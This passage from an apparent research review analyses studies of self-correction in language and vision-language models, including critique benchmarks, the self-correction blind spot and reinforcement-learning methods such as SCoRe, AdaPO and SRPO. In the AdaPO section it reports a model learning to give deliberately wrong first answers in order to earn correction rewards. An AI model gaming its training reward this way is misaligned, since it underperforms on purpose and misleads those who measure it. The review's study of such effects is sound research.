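|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.9% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| ViP-LLaVA 13B | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 53.1% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% | 53.3% |

Rereading lowered the accuracy of all four models, and GPT-4V lost 17 points. Giving the models correct verdicts on their answers raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, although the verdicts included no hint of the right label. Part of this gain was automatic because the models never revised a right answer, as with the answer key in Huang and colleagues' tests. The models also had several chances to guess again.

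Visual prompts made the verdicts more useful. After one round of correct verdicts, LLaVA-1.5 reached 41.0%. This rose to 43.3% when the researchers started its reply with a phrase that directed it to the feedback, and to 45.4% when they also marked the region in the picture.

The models' own verdicts are more relevant to self-correction. Cropping the picture gave the model new image vectors but no new information about the label, because the question already specified the region. With this kind of check, CogVLM's F1 score for spotting its own errors rose from 21.9 to as much as 40.7. But the researchers also changed the question from an open request for a review to a yes-or-no judgment, so the result doesn't show whether the change to the picture or the question mattered more.

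The models did not always give the right label even when the feedback stated it. LLaVA-1.5 gave it 94.8% of the time, but ViP-LLaVA only 75.0%.

### Newer models

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, varied the amount of help given to more recent models. They used GPT-5 to write solutions to image questions, each with one deliberate error in perceiving the picture, using background knowledge, understanding the question or reasoning. Models answered a sample of 200 questions with no help, with the faulty solution in view, with the faulty step pointed out, and with the type of error named. The table gives each model's accuracy without help and the change in percentage points with each kind of help.

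| Model | Accuracy on question alone | Change with faulty solution | Change with faulty step pointed out | Change with error type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | +1.5 | +3.0 | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | +0.5 | +2.0 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 78.5% | +1.5 | +4.0 | +6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 |

Naming the type of error doesn't reveal the right answer, so the models couldn't just copy it. GPT-5.2 still answered 18 more questions correctly with this hint than with the faulty solution alone. This supports the view that difficulty diagnosing errors limits even fairly recent models. Pointing out the faulty step gained GPT-5.2 only three questions, too few to mean much in a sample of 200. Llama 4 Maverick gained little from any of the hints, which again suggests that using feedback is a separate skill.

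The full benchmark has 1,997 solutions, all faulty, so it can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm. When Shi and colleagues told models that each solution contained an error and asked for its type, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 66.7%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. When the models also had to decide whether there was an error at all, Gemini fell to 61.4%, GPT-5.2 went from 64.3% to 58.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick went from 39.5% to 18.1%. So models are still reluctant to call a solution wrong, though the stronger ones are much less so.

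The researchers also tested whether models could answer the questions whose errors they had tried to diagnose. GPT-5.2 answered 87.0% of the questions for which it had named the error type correctly, and 71.5% of those for which it had not. The difference fits the claim that a model's feedback depends on what it knows, although easier questions may also have errors that are easier to diagnose. Even so, GPT-5.2 could often solve a problem when it had misdiagnosed someone else's mistake in it.

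Scores look higher on some other tests. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CRITIC*, asked models whether each of 4,471 answers was right. OpenAI's o4-mini judged 90% of them correctly and GPT-4o 83%. Larger models did better. Google's Gemma 3 scored 55% at 4 billion parameters, 74% at 12 billion and 78% at 27 billion. These figures are accuracies, so they aren't comparable with F1 scores for finding errors. GPT-4o also helped produce the correctness labels.

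Models generally scored lower when asked to write a critique that would help correct a poor answer than when writing ordinary critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.8 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for ordinary critiques, and o4-mini scored 6.2, compared with 7.9. However, GPT-4.1 did the scoring, and it tended to reward longer critiques. None of these benchmarks tested the leading systems of late 2026.

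### The same error from the user and from the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran the second version of the experiment on 14 open language models, using text only. None of them was a reasoning model, the kind whose developers train it to work through a problem at length before answering. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the words "The answer is 3" appear as the start of the model's own reply, which it can continue. The self-correction blind spot measures the difference:

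blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

On school mathematics, for example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user and 1.9% of the time when the error was its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652, or 97%. The average blind spot across all 14 models and three sets of problems was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the model's error and let it continue. The table gives average accuracy.

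| Problems | Error in the model's output | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, errors from real model solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models clearly had the ability to solve most of these problems but did not use it. As in Shah and colleagues' test, though, every initial answer was wrong, so the damage rate is unknown.

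The two conditions differ in more than authorship. After a user's message, the model starts a new reply, but after its own wrong answer, which may already look complete, it can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. Part of the blind spot may be a tendency to stop once an answer looks complete, which "Wait" interrupts.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can run with or without extended reasoning, using the same weights. Its average accuracy after its own error was 84.3% with reasoning and 11.7% without, but adding "Wait" in the non-reasoning mode raised accuracy to 86.8%. Two closed models without extended reasoning had intermediate blind spots, averaging 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

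Tsui attributes the problem to the data used after pretraining. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets of text from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such text, the model's accuracy on school mathematics after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

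The reported 76% drop in the blind spot somewhat overstates the improvement, because accuracy after the user's errors also fell on two of the three problem sets. Still, a small amount of distillation made the model use what it already knew. It can hardly have learned the missing arithmetic from the examples, since over 98% of them had nothing to do with mathematics.

In a further experiment, Tsui computed the average difference between Llama-3.1-8B's activations when an error was its own and when it was the user's, then changed the activations directly. Subtracting three times this difference while the model processed its own error raised accuracy in school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

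### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a theory of the blind spot in July 2026. A model's internal state changes with every token it writes. They describe how a small disturbance in that state grows or shrinks over a stretch of text, and summarise this with a number called the spectral radius, ρ. Repeated disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" activates self-correction exactly when the relative size of its effect on the state, κ, satisfies:

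κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

The proof doesn't support this condition. Its algebra shows that κ must be smaller than the right-hand side to keep disturbances from growing, but the proof then reverses the inequality with a verbal argument. The right-hand side is also zero at ρ = 1 and negative above it, so any word would pass the test in exactly the cases where the theory predicts a blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" with a calculation at ρ = 0.95, where their own theorem implies there is no blind spot to remove.

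The theory also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state, but Tsui's experiment used the same text for both.

Two conventionally fine-tuned models had ρ above 1.2 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had ρ below 0.85 and blind spots below 10%. But the pairs were also trained differently, so this doesn't show that ρ causes the blind spots. Tsui's explanation has better support, because Tsui changed the suspected causes, by fine-tuning and by altering activations, and the models' behaviour changed with them.

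### Missing ability or unused ability

The blind spot can't explain the poor critiques that Wu and colleagues found. It suggests that models have an ability to find errors but don't use it. Wu and colleagues put the answers in the prompt and told the models to look for errors, which is close to the condition in which Tsui's models did well. Wu's models still critiqued the answers poorly, which suggests that they lack the ability.

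The errors themselves probably account for much of the difference. Tsui planted many of the errors in problems the models could solve, while the image study used real mistakes by vision-language models, often in reading the picture. Tsui also collected real errors that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made on mathematics and factual questions. Even when these errors were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a hard test because it includes only questions the model had already got wrong, and some of the remaining failures may also come from the models not looking closely enough.

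A model can fail to correct itself because it never starts checking or because it checks and misses the error. Adding the word "Wait" and training on examples of correction help with the first problem. LookBack and cropped images help with the second, which shows that some of the ability that seemed to be missing was also present but unused.

Tsui's experiments contained no images, so it is unclear how far the blind spot extends to them. Adding "Wait" does not change the image vectors, so it may help more with a slip in reasoning than with a misread chart. Vision-language models also cannot be relied on to catch a user's errors. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested whether 14 models would point out flaws in a user's request without being asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 40.2% of the flaws and Gemini 3 Pro detected 37.4%. Flaws that were only in the image were especially hard to detect.

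A direct test would take a vision-language model's own mistakes about pictures and present each one both as the user's and as the model's. It would also include correct answers, to measure how many the model changes to wrong ones. If the model corrected a misreading only when it was presented as the user's, better training could remove the failure. If the model missed the error in both cases, even with a method such as LookBack, the more likely cause would be a limit in its knowledge or perception.

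## Tests of models asked to check their own answers

Many of the models in the last section reviewed another model's answer or received a hint. In ordinary use, a model has only its own answer and the picture. Researchers test what it can gain from checking itself by asking it to revise an answer or pick the best of several, and by studying the reflection that reasoning models produce unprompted. The vision-language models in these tests had 2 to 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading commercial systems.

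### Asking a model to revise its answer

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models' answers to text questions could get worse when the models reviewed them without outside help. In October 2024, He and colleagues tested whether the same happens with questions about images. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and then revised each answer once. One review prompt told the model to find problems with its answer. The others asked it to check for missed details, for a misread context, or for gaps in its understanding of the whole scene. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

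| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After checking details | After checking context | After checking the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 63.7% | 52.9% | 57.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 63.4% | 50.2% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.1% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 28.1% | 38.5% |

When models were asked to check their own answers, accuracy rose in only 2 of the 72 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, by 0.6 and 3.0 points. Further rounds of checking didn't help. MiniCPM's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 61.7% to 48.5% after one round and to 42.6% after three.

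Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing answers rather than poor judgment. After the context prompt, LLaVA scored 12% on one benchmark, about half of what random guessing among four options would give. That prompt asks whether the model has interpreted the scene correctly, and a small model may reply only that it has, without repeating its choice for the scoring program to read.

Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2026), also found that self-review lowered the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on seven of eight benchmarks. Its average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. The largest drop, from 83.9% to 71.9%, was on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams.

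One prompt included the warning that "there might be an error in the solution", but such suggestive wording can't explain all of the losses in these studies. The prompt about missed details used by He and colleagues doesn't presume an error. It did the least harm on average, but it still lowered the three models' scores by 6 to 11 points.

### Training on a model's own reviews

He et al. then collected the cases in which a review had changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse, and paired the two responses from each case. They used direct preference optimization to train the model on these pairs, making the right response in each more likely and the wrong one less likely.

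In tests by He and colleagues, training on both right and wrong responses raised the accuracy of four models' first answers by 1.2 to 1.9 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the gain was 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 when the researchers fine-tuned it on the right responses alone, so the wrong responses were useful too. They describe the method as free of external feedback, but they needed an answer key to sort the responses. They aimed to make review unnecessary, and their main results don't show whether the trained models became better at reviewing their answers.

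Wang, Guo and colleagues tried to make self-review work. Their first attempt, GRPO with fixed rewards, failed in two ways. When the reward for correcting an error was larger than the reward for keeping a right answer, the model learned to give wrong first answers that it could then correct, and its initial accuracy collapsed. When the reward for keeping a right answer was larger, the second answer hardly improved on the first.

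Their remedy, Adaptive Policy Optimization (AdaPO), sets the rewards for each question according to how often the model's first attempts at it are wrong. Above a threshold of 60%, correcting an error earns more. Below it, keeping a right answer earns more. In the paper's example, half of the first attempts are wrong, and the rewards are as follows:

- 1.1 for keeping a right answer
- 0.9 for correcting a wrong one
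- −0.75 for spoiling a right one
- −1.25 for staying wrong

When correction earns more, AdaPO also tightens the limit on how far training can change the model's first answers, which discourages deliberate errors.

The table gives average accuracy over the eight benchmarks after different kinds of training. SCoRe is an earlier two-stage reinforcement learning method for self-correction.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | First answer | After self-review | Change |
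|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 50.2% | −5.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 47.8% | −3.4 |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 55.8% | −1.2 |
| SCoRe | 51.8% | 54.3% | +2.5 |
| AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | +2.6 |

Reviewing answers raised SCoRe's accuracy almost as much as AdaPO's, but only because SCoRe's first answers had become less accurate. Even its revised answers were less accurate than the untrained model's first answers. AdaPO improved both first and revised answers, and its revised answers were more accurate than its first answers on all eight benchmarks.

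So the damage that review did to the untrained model was not a fixed property of its pretraining. It is less clear what the model learned. Wang, Guo and colleagues used the same prompt in training and testing, and AdaPO had the lowest damage rate of any method, so the model may partly have learned to stop overreacting to the warning. That would still be an improvement, but a different one from learning to find errors it couldn't find before.

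### Choosing the best of several answers

Picking the best of several answers tests a model's judgment more directly than revision does. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of self-verification with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no judgment. Suppose a model answers a geometry question four times and gets 12, 12, 15 and 9. If the right answer is 15, voting wrongly picks 12, but a model that judges its answers well could still pick 15.

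The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-2B and five Qwen-based models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA. For the last three columns, each model answered every question four times.

| Model | Single answer | Self-verified, with image | Self-verified, without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
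| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

Voting improved on a single answer for all six models, while self-verification with the image did so for only three. The researchers also tried eight answers per question and repeated both tests on MathVista, a broader collection of 1,000 visual mathematics problems. Voting beat self-verification with the image in 19 of the 20 comparisons for the five trained models. The exception was R1-VL-7B with four answers on GeoQA, where self-verification won by about three questions.

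A model can have some ability to verify its answers even when voting beats self-verification. R1-VL-7B, for example, had a generation-verification gap of 4.9 points, if its single-answer score stands in for average accuracy. The two smallest models show the effect of training, because R1-VL-2B is a trained version of Qwen2-VL-2B. Training nearly doubled the accuracy of single answers but didn't make the model better at verifying, since self-verification added about as much before training (2.5 points) as after it (2.0 points).

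VLAA-Thinker-3B lost 16.7 points through self-verification, more than poor judgment alone would explain. Picking one of the four answers at random should score about as well as giving a single answer, so a model that does much worse must either consistently favor wrong answers or fail to make a proper choice. Wu, Li and colleagues observed that the VLAA models tended to solve the question again when prompted to choose a response.

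The judging prompt may have contributed to these results. It showed the model all the candidate answers and required a reply that began "I choose response", then gave a number and a reason. The model therefore had to choose before writing any analysis, although it was trained to reason first. Wu, Li and colleagues used only this prompt. In He and colleagues' tests of revision, results for the same model differed by 6 to 14 points between the best and worst prompts, so another judging prompt might have changed Wu, Li and colleagues' results considerably. A fairer test would let the model examine each answer before choosing.

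#### Whether the judge uses the image

Wu, Li and colleagues also argue that models verify better without the image, which would suggest that the models make little use of it. On GeoQA, removing the image raised VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy from 27.5% to 31.6%, as this claim predicts, but lowered R1-VL-7B's from 44.6% to 43.9%.

Across all 20 comparisons, removing the image helped in 10, hurt in 9 and made no difference in one, for an average gain of only 0.1 points. The effect varied between benchmarks even for the same model. With four answers per question, VLAA-Thinker-7B gained 1.9 points without the image on GeoQA but lost 7.3 on MathVista.

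An average effect near zero is still surprising, because a judge that can see the image should catch misreadings that a blind one can't. The candidate answers may already describe the image well enough for a blind judge to compare them. Or the models may barely use the image while judging, since attention to it can fade as the text grows longer. This second explanation would fit *VISCO*, where models were worse at critiquing perception than reasoning. But removing the image alone can't show which explanation is correct.

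### Reflection that starts without a prompt

Reasoning models often review their work without being asked. Developers call it an "aha moment" when a model identifies a mistake and changes its approach. Wu, Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to find responses in which a model checked its work or backtracked, and concluded that these responses were no more accurate than others.

Their figures also show some unused potential. In 19.5% of the cases where VL-Rethinker-7B's final answer was wrong, one of its unselected responses contained both an aha moment and the right answer, compared with only 2.7% for R1-VL-2B. This doesn't show that reflection produced the right answers, because a response can include a check that doesn't change its answer.

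Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what changes during reflection in eight text-only reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. Each model produced 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers treated the text between each possible answer and the next as a reflection.

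More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of each model's text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

#### Why rare correction doesn't prove inability

The 2% figure is a share of all reflections, including those that follow a right answer and so have nothing to correct. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right the first time, and reflects three times on every problem. If it repairs 4 of its 20 errors, its repair rate is 20%, but only 4 of its 300 reflections, or 1.3%, are corrective.

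Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% when Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop its reasoning at the first answer. If the detector worked perfectly, about 19% of first answers were wrong, and further reflection corrected a net fifth of them. Part of the drop may instead come from the detector stopping the reasoning too early. On AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems, stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

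The count also excludes corrections made before the first answer. If a model fixes an algebra slip in its working, its first answer simply counts as right. The errors that remain are therefore the ones that earlier checking failed to catch. Models also reflected more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, so many reflections came where they were least needed.

A low correction rate can also reflect unused ability, as with the errors that models fixed only after Tsui added "Wait". Because the rate is measured under particular conditions, it doesn't establish how well the same model would do with a better method of checking.

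#### What reflection adds in training

Kang and colleagues also tested whether examples of reflection teach models to correct themselves. They took worked solutions from stronger reasoning models and cut them off at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting datasets, each containing 28 million tokens.

Models trained on solutions with six answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on solutions with one. But 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 from corrections. The researchers suggest that repeated reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

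Adding examples of successful correction to the training data made little difference. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. Llama's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one was 5.0% with no such examples and 5.3% when every solution contained one. Its final accuracy was 26.9% and 26.6%, respectively.

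Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two text-only MiroMind-M1 models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. An ordinary reward for the final answer is the same whether the model was right from the start or corrected itself, so unlike AdaPO's rewards, it does not specifically encourage correction.

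### Gains reported without training

Two studies from 2026 report that better prompts alone can make self-correction work in vision-language models. Both methods use more computation than a single answer requires, so the gains could come from the content of the prompts, the extra attempts, or outside information.

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether emotional messages help models correct their answers. A target model answers a question about a picture, and a separate model, Gemma3-12B, judges whether the answer is acceptable. If it isn't, the target model receives the picture and question again with a message such as "I'm feeling really sad and disappointed right now". Gemma then chooses between the old answer and the new one.

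The target model receives the emotional message only when another model has rejected its first answer, and that other model also makes the final choice. The method is therefore not intrinsic self-correction, even though the message doesn't contain the right answer. In the published algorithm, the target model doesn't see its first answer when it tries again, so the method is closer to drawing a second answer and letting an outside judge choose.

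Self-checking raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AI2D from 51.2% to 53.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 61.0% to 62.5%. On MathVista, it replaced 335 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 1,000 answers, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% because the changes corrected as many answers as they made wrong.

The largest improvements started from suspiciously low scores. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from about 51% to 81% on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its initial F1 score was 3.4, which suggests that it was answering "no" to almost everything. On RealWorldQA it rose from 40.0% to 54.5%. The older LLaVA model started at 53.6% there, even though it did much worse than Qwen2-VL-7B on MathVista. The method may have produced these gains more by correcting a problem in the setup than by improving the model's reasoning.

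Nguyen and colleagues compared emotional messages with other prompts on VLSafe, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. LLaVA complied with 71.6% of the requests at first, with about 49% after a plain instruction to review its answer, and with 31.2% after an emotional message. The wording mattered, but a model can improve on this test by refusing more often, which is different from finding an error in its reading of a chart. The researchers also used LLaVA as its own judge, which is closer to self-correction. It then complied with 50.3% of the requests, compared with 40.1% when Gemma was the judge in the same experiment.

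In *OCR-Agent*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only one model, RolmOCR-7B, which specialises in reading text in images. In each of three rounds, the model writes a reflection on its last answer and then revises that answer. The prompts rule out actions the model can't carry out, such as enhancing the image, and include its earlier reflections so that it doesn't repeat a failed approach. These prompts guide the model without giving it information about the right answer, so the method counts as intrinsic.

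The new method raised RolmOCR's average score on the English part of OCRBench v2, a test of reading and understanding text in images, from 38.4 to 51.0. Self-Refine, a standard method of repeated feedback and revision, reached 43.4. On the Chinese part, the new method raised the score from 37.7 to 54.7, and Self-Refine reached 39.4.

The comparison with Self-Refine is fairer than the one with a single answer, because both methods revise over several rounds. A first answer followed by three rounds of reflection and revision requires seven responses. Wen and colleagues don't compare this with a majority vote over seven answers, which would show whether reflection makes better use of the same computation. Voting works only where answers can match exactly, so it would suit the multiple-choice and short-answer questions better than long transcriptions.

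The researchers tested each of their two additions separately. In all 13 task categories, the scores for Self-Refine, the two partial versions and the full method rise in equal steps, to within 0.1 points. For recognising Chinese text, for example, the four scores are 37.7, 50.8, 63.9 and 77.0, each 13.1 points above the last. Measured results rarely rise so evenly across such different tasks, so these gains need independent replication before they count as strong evidence for self-correction.

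## Training experiments that reward reflection

The gains from prompting alone were doubtful, but AdaPO showed that well-chosen rewards can make a harmful review useful. Several other teams have used reinforcement learning to teach models to reflect. Their results need careful reading, because a model that answers, reflects and answers again can raise its final score without getting better at reflection, by answering more accurately the first time and then repeating that answer.

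### Better first answers or better corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on text-only mathematics problems and rewarded it only for its second answer to each one. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model also soon stopped changing its answers, because it received the same reward for repeating a right answer as for correcting a wrong one.

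Their remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for its second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus (a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0):

bonus = 10 × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

The table gives results on 500 test problems, with the researchers' figures converted into repair and damage rates.

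| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

SCoRe raised the accuracy of second answers by 23 percentage points. Most of the gain on these problems, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Better first answers added 7.4 points, and correcting more wrong answers added only 1.2.

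In programming, by contrast, the training did improve correction itself. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. The accuracy of its first answers fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but the accuracy of its second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The repair rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 32%.

Fine-tuning worked less well, partly because its training examples came from the original model. As training went on, the fine-tuned model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its latest attempts.

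Self-correction with SCoRe also improved on majority voting alone when both used the same number of solutions, a comparison that many evaluations of self-correction omit. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 separate attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5 points.

### Rethinking without a teacher

In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models to reflect, without help from a stronger model. They first addressed a problem with GRPO, in which fewer attempts provide a useful signal as training goes on. Their method, selective sample replay, stores attempts with a non-zero advantage and uses them to fill gaps in later batches. It favours attempts with a large positive or negative advantage, such as the only right answer in a group of eight.

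This made the models more accurate, but they still rarely reflected. The researchers therefore added forced rethinking, in which they appended a phrase to some of the model's finished responses during training, prompting it to verify, correct or question its work, and the model continued from there. If it reached the right answer, the whole response became an example for supervised fine-tuning, which ran alongside the reinforcement learning. The only outside information was whether the final answer was right.

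The table shows how each step affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over five benchmarks of mathematical and general reasoning.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 42.7 |
| GRPO, dropping questions with no signal | 43.5 |
| GRPO with selective sample replay | 45.2 |
| The same, plus forced rethinking | 46.6 |

Forced rethinking contributed 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained. To see whether the model could already rethink without this training, Wang and colleagues took the version trained only with sample replay and made it rethink every answer at test time. Its accuracy rose on every benchmark, although it sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with pictures, rethinking raised its score by 2.49%, or about 0.7 points. The version trained with forced rethinking scored 8.46% higher than the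 replay-only version did without rethinking, a difference of about 2.5 points.

The training helped more than a forced review did, but the comparison uses only the two models' final scores, and the trained model's first answers may also have improved. Kang and colleagues found that training text-only models on repeated reflections mostly improved their first answers. The filter in forced rethinking also keeps responses that were right from the start and merely confirmed, so some of the examples show no correction.

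VL-Rethinker learned to reflect selectively. It rethought its answers unprompted, and much more often on some benchmarks than on others. This suggests that a model can learn to reflect without a stronger teacher, although the researchers supplied the trigger phrases that started the habit.

### Adding a teacher's reflections

Wan and colleagues used a stronger teacher in SRPO, the method with which they claim to exceed the limits set in pretraining. They had Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters answer image questions, and selected 10,000 of the responses, about 30% right and 70% wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini received each question with its picture, the response and the correct answer, and wrote a reflection critiquing the response. They then trained the student model on its own response, followed by the teacher's reflection and the correct answer.

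The published training formula covers the whole sequence, including the student's first response. Unless the researchers left that part out in practice, the student learned to reproduce its own wrong answers in most examples. The examples also go straight from the reflection to the correct answer, so the student had no second round of reasoning to learn from.

#### What the reward favours

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. It receives a reward of up to 0.85 for correct formatting and suitable length, even if both answers are wrong. The rest of the reward depends on whether each answer is right.

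| First answer → second answer | Accuracy reward | Reflection reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right → wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reflection reward looks as if it favours correction, since fixing an error earns twice as much as keeping a right answer. But the accuracy reward goes to the first answer, and the two together reduce to a simple sum:

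total = 0.25 × score of first answer + 0.5 × score of second answer

A correct second answer adds 0.5 to the total whether the first was right or wrong, so there is no extra reward for correcting a mistake. The best strategy is to answer correctly the first time and then repeat the answer. Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe to avoid this outcome.

The reward also does not depend on the content of the reflection. In one example that Wan and colleagues present as effective self-reflection, the question gives angle 1 as 123 degrees and asks for angle 11. The model reasons that the angles are equal but then answers 57. In its reflection, it misses this slip and instead disputes that they are corresponding angles. In its second solution, it answers 123, reasoning that the angles must be equal because of some configuration "not detailed in the problem statement". The model receives the full reward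 for a correction even though it misdiagnosed the error.

#### Separating the teacher from the reward

Wan and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the 7-billion-parameter model. The first column of scores below averages five tests: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and a physics test. The second column leaves out the physics test.

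| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All five tests | Without physics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reflections | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 50.3 | 49.5 |
| Reflection reward, no fine-tuning | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| Fine-tuning and reflection reward (SRPO) | 53.5 | 51.7 |

SRPO scored 3.7 points higher than GRPO on all five tests. Without the teacher's reflections, it scored 1.4 points higher than GRPO, so those reflections account for the other 2.3 points, or about 60% of the lead.

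Even the 1.4-point advantage over GRPO depends heavily on the physics test. The reflection reward raised the physics score by 5.1 points over GRPO but left the MathVision score unchanged and slightly lowered the MMMU-Pro score. Without physics, the advantage shrinks to half a point, and the reflection reward does no better than GRPO with two rounds of ordinary thinking. Wan and colleagues describe physics as new to the model, but their training data included physics questions from PhyX and problems from MMK12, which also supplies the physics test.

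A separate experiment kept the fine-tuning and removed only the part of the reward that depends on the outcome of reflection. The average fell from 53.5 to 52.0, so that part of the reward seems to help, at least in a model that has already learned from the teacher.

What the model learned from the teacher's reflections is less clear. In SRPO, they added 2.2 points without reinforcement learning and 2.3 points with it. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, demonstrations of good habits made reinforcement learning far more effective. SRPO's similar gains suggest that the reflections modestly improved the model's knowledge or skill, rather than teaching it a habit that later training could build on. The SRPO researchers could have tested this by training another copy on o4-mini's ordinary solutions, without the reflections, but they didn't.

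#### Whether SRPO passes the limits of pretraining

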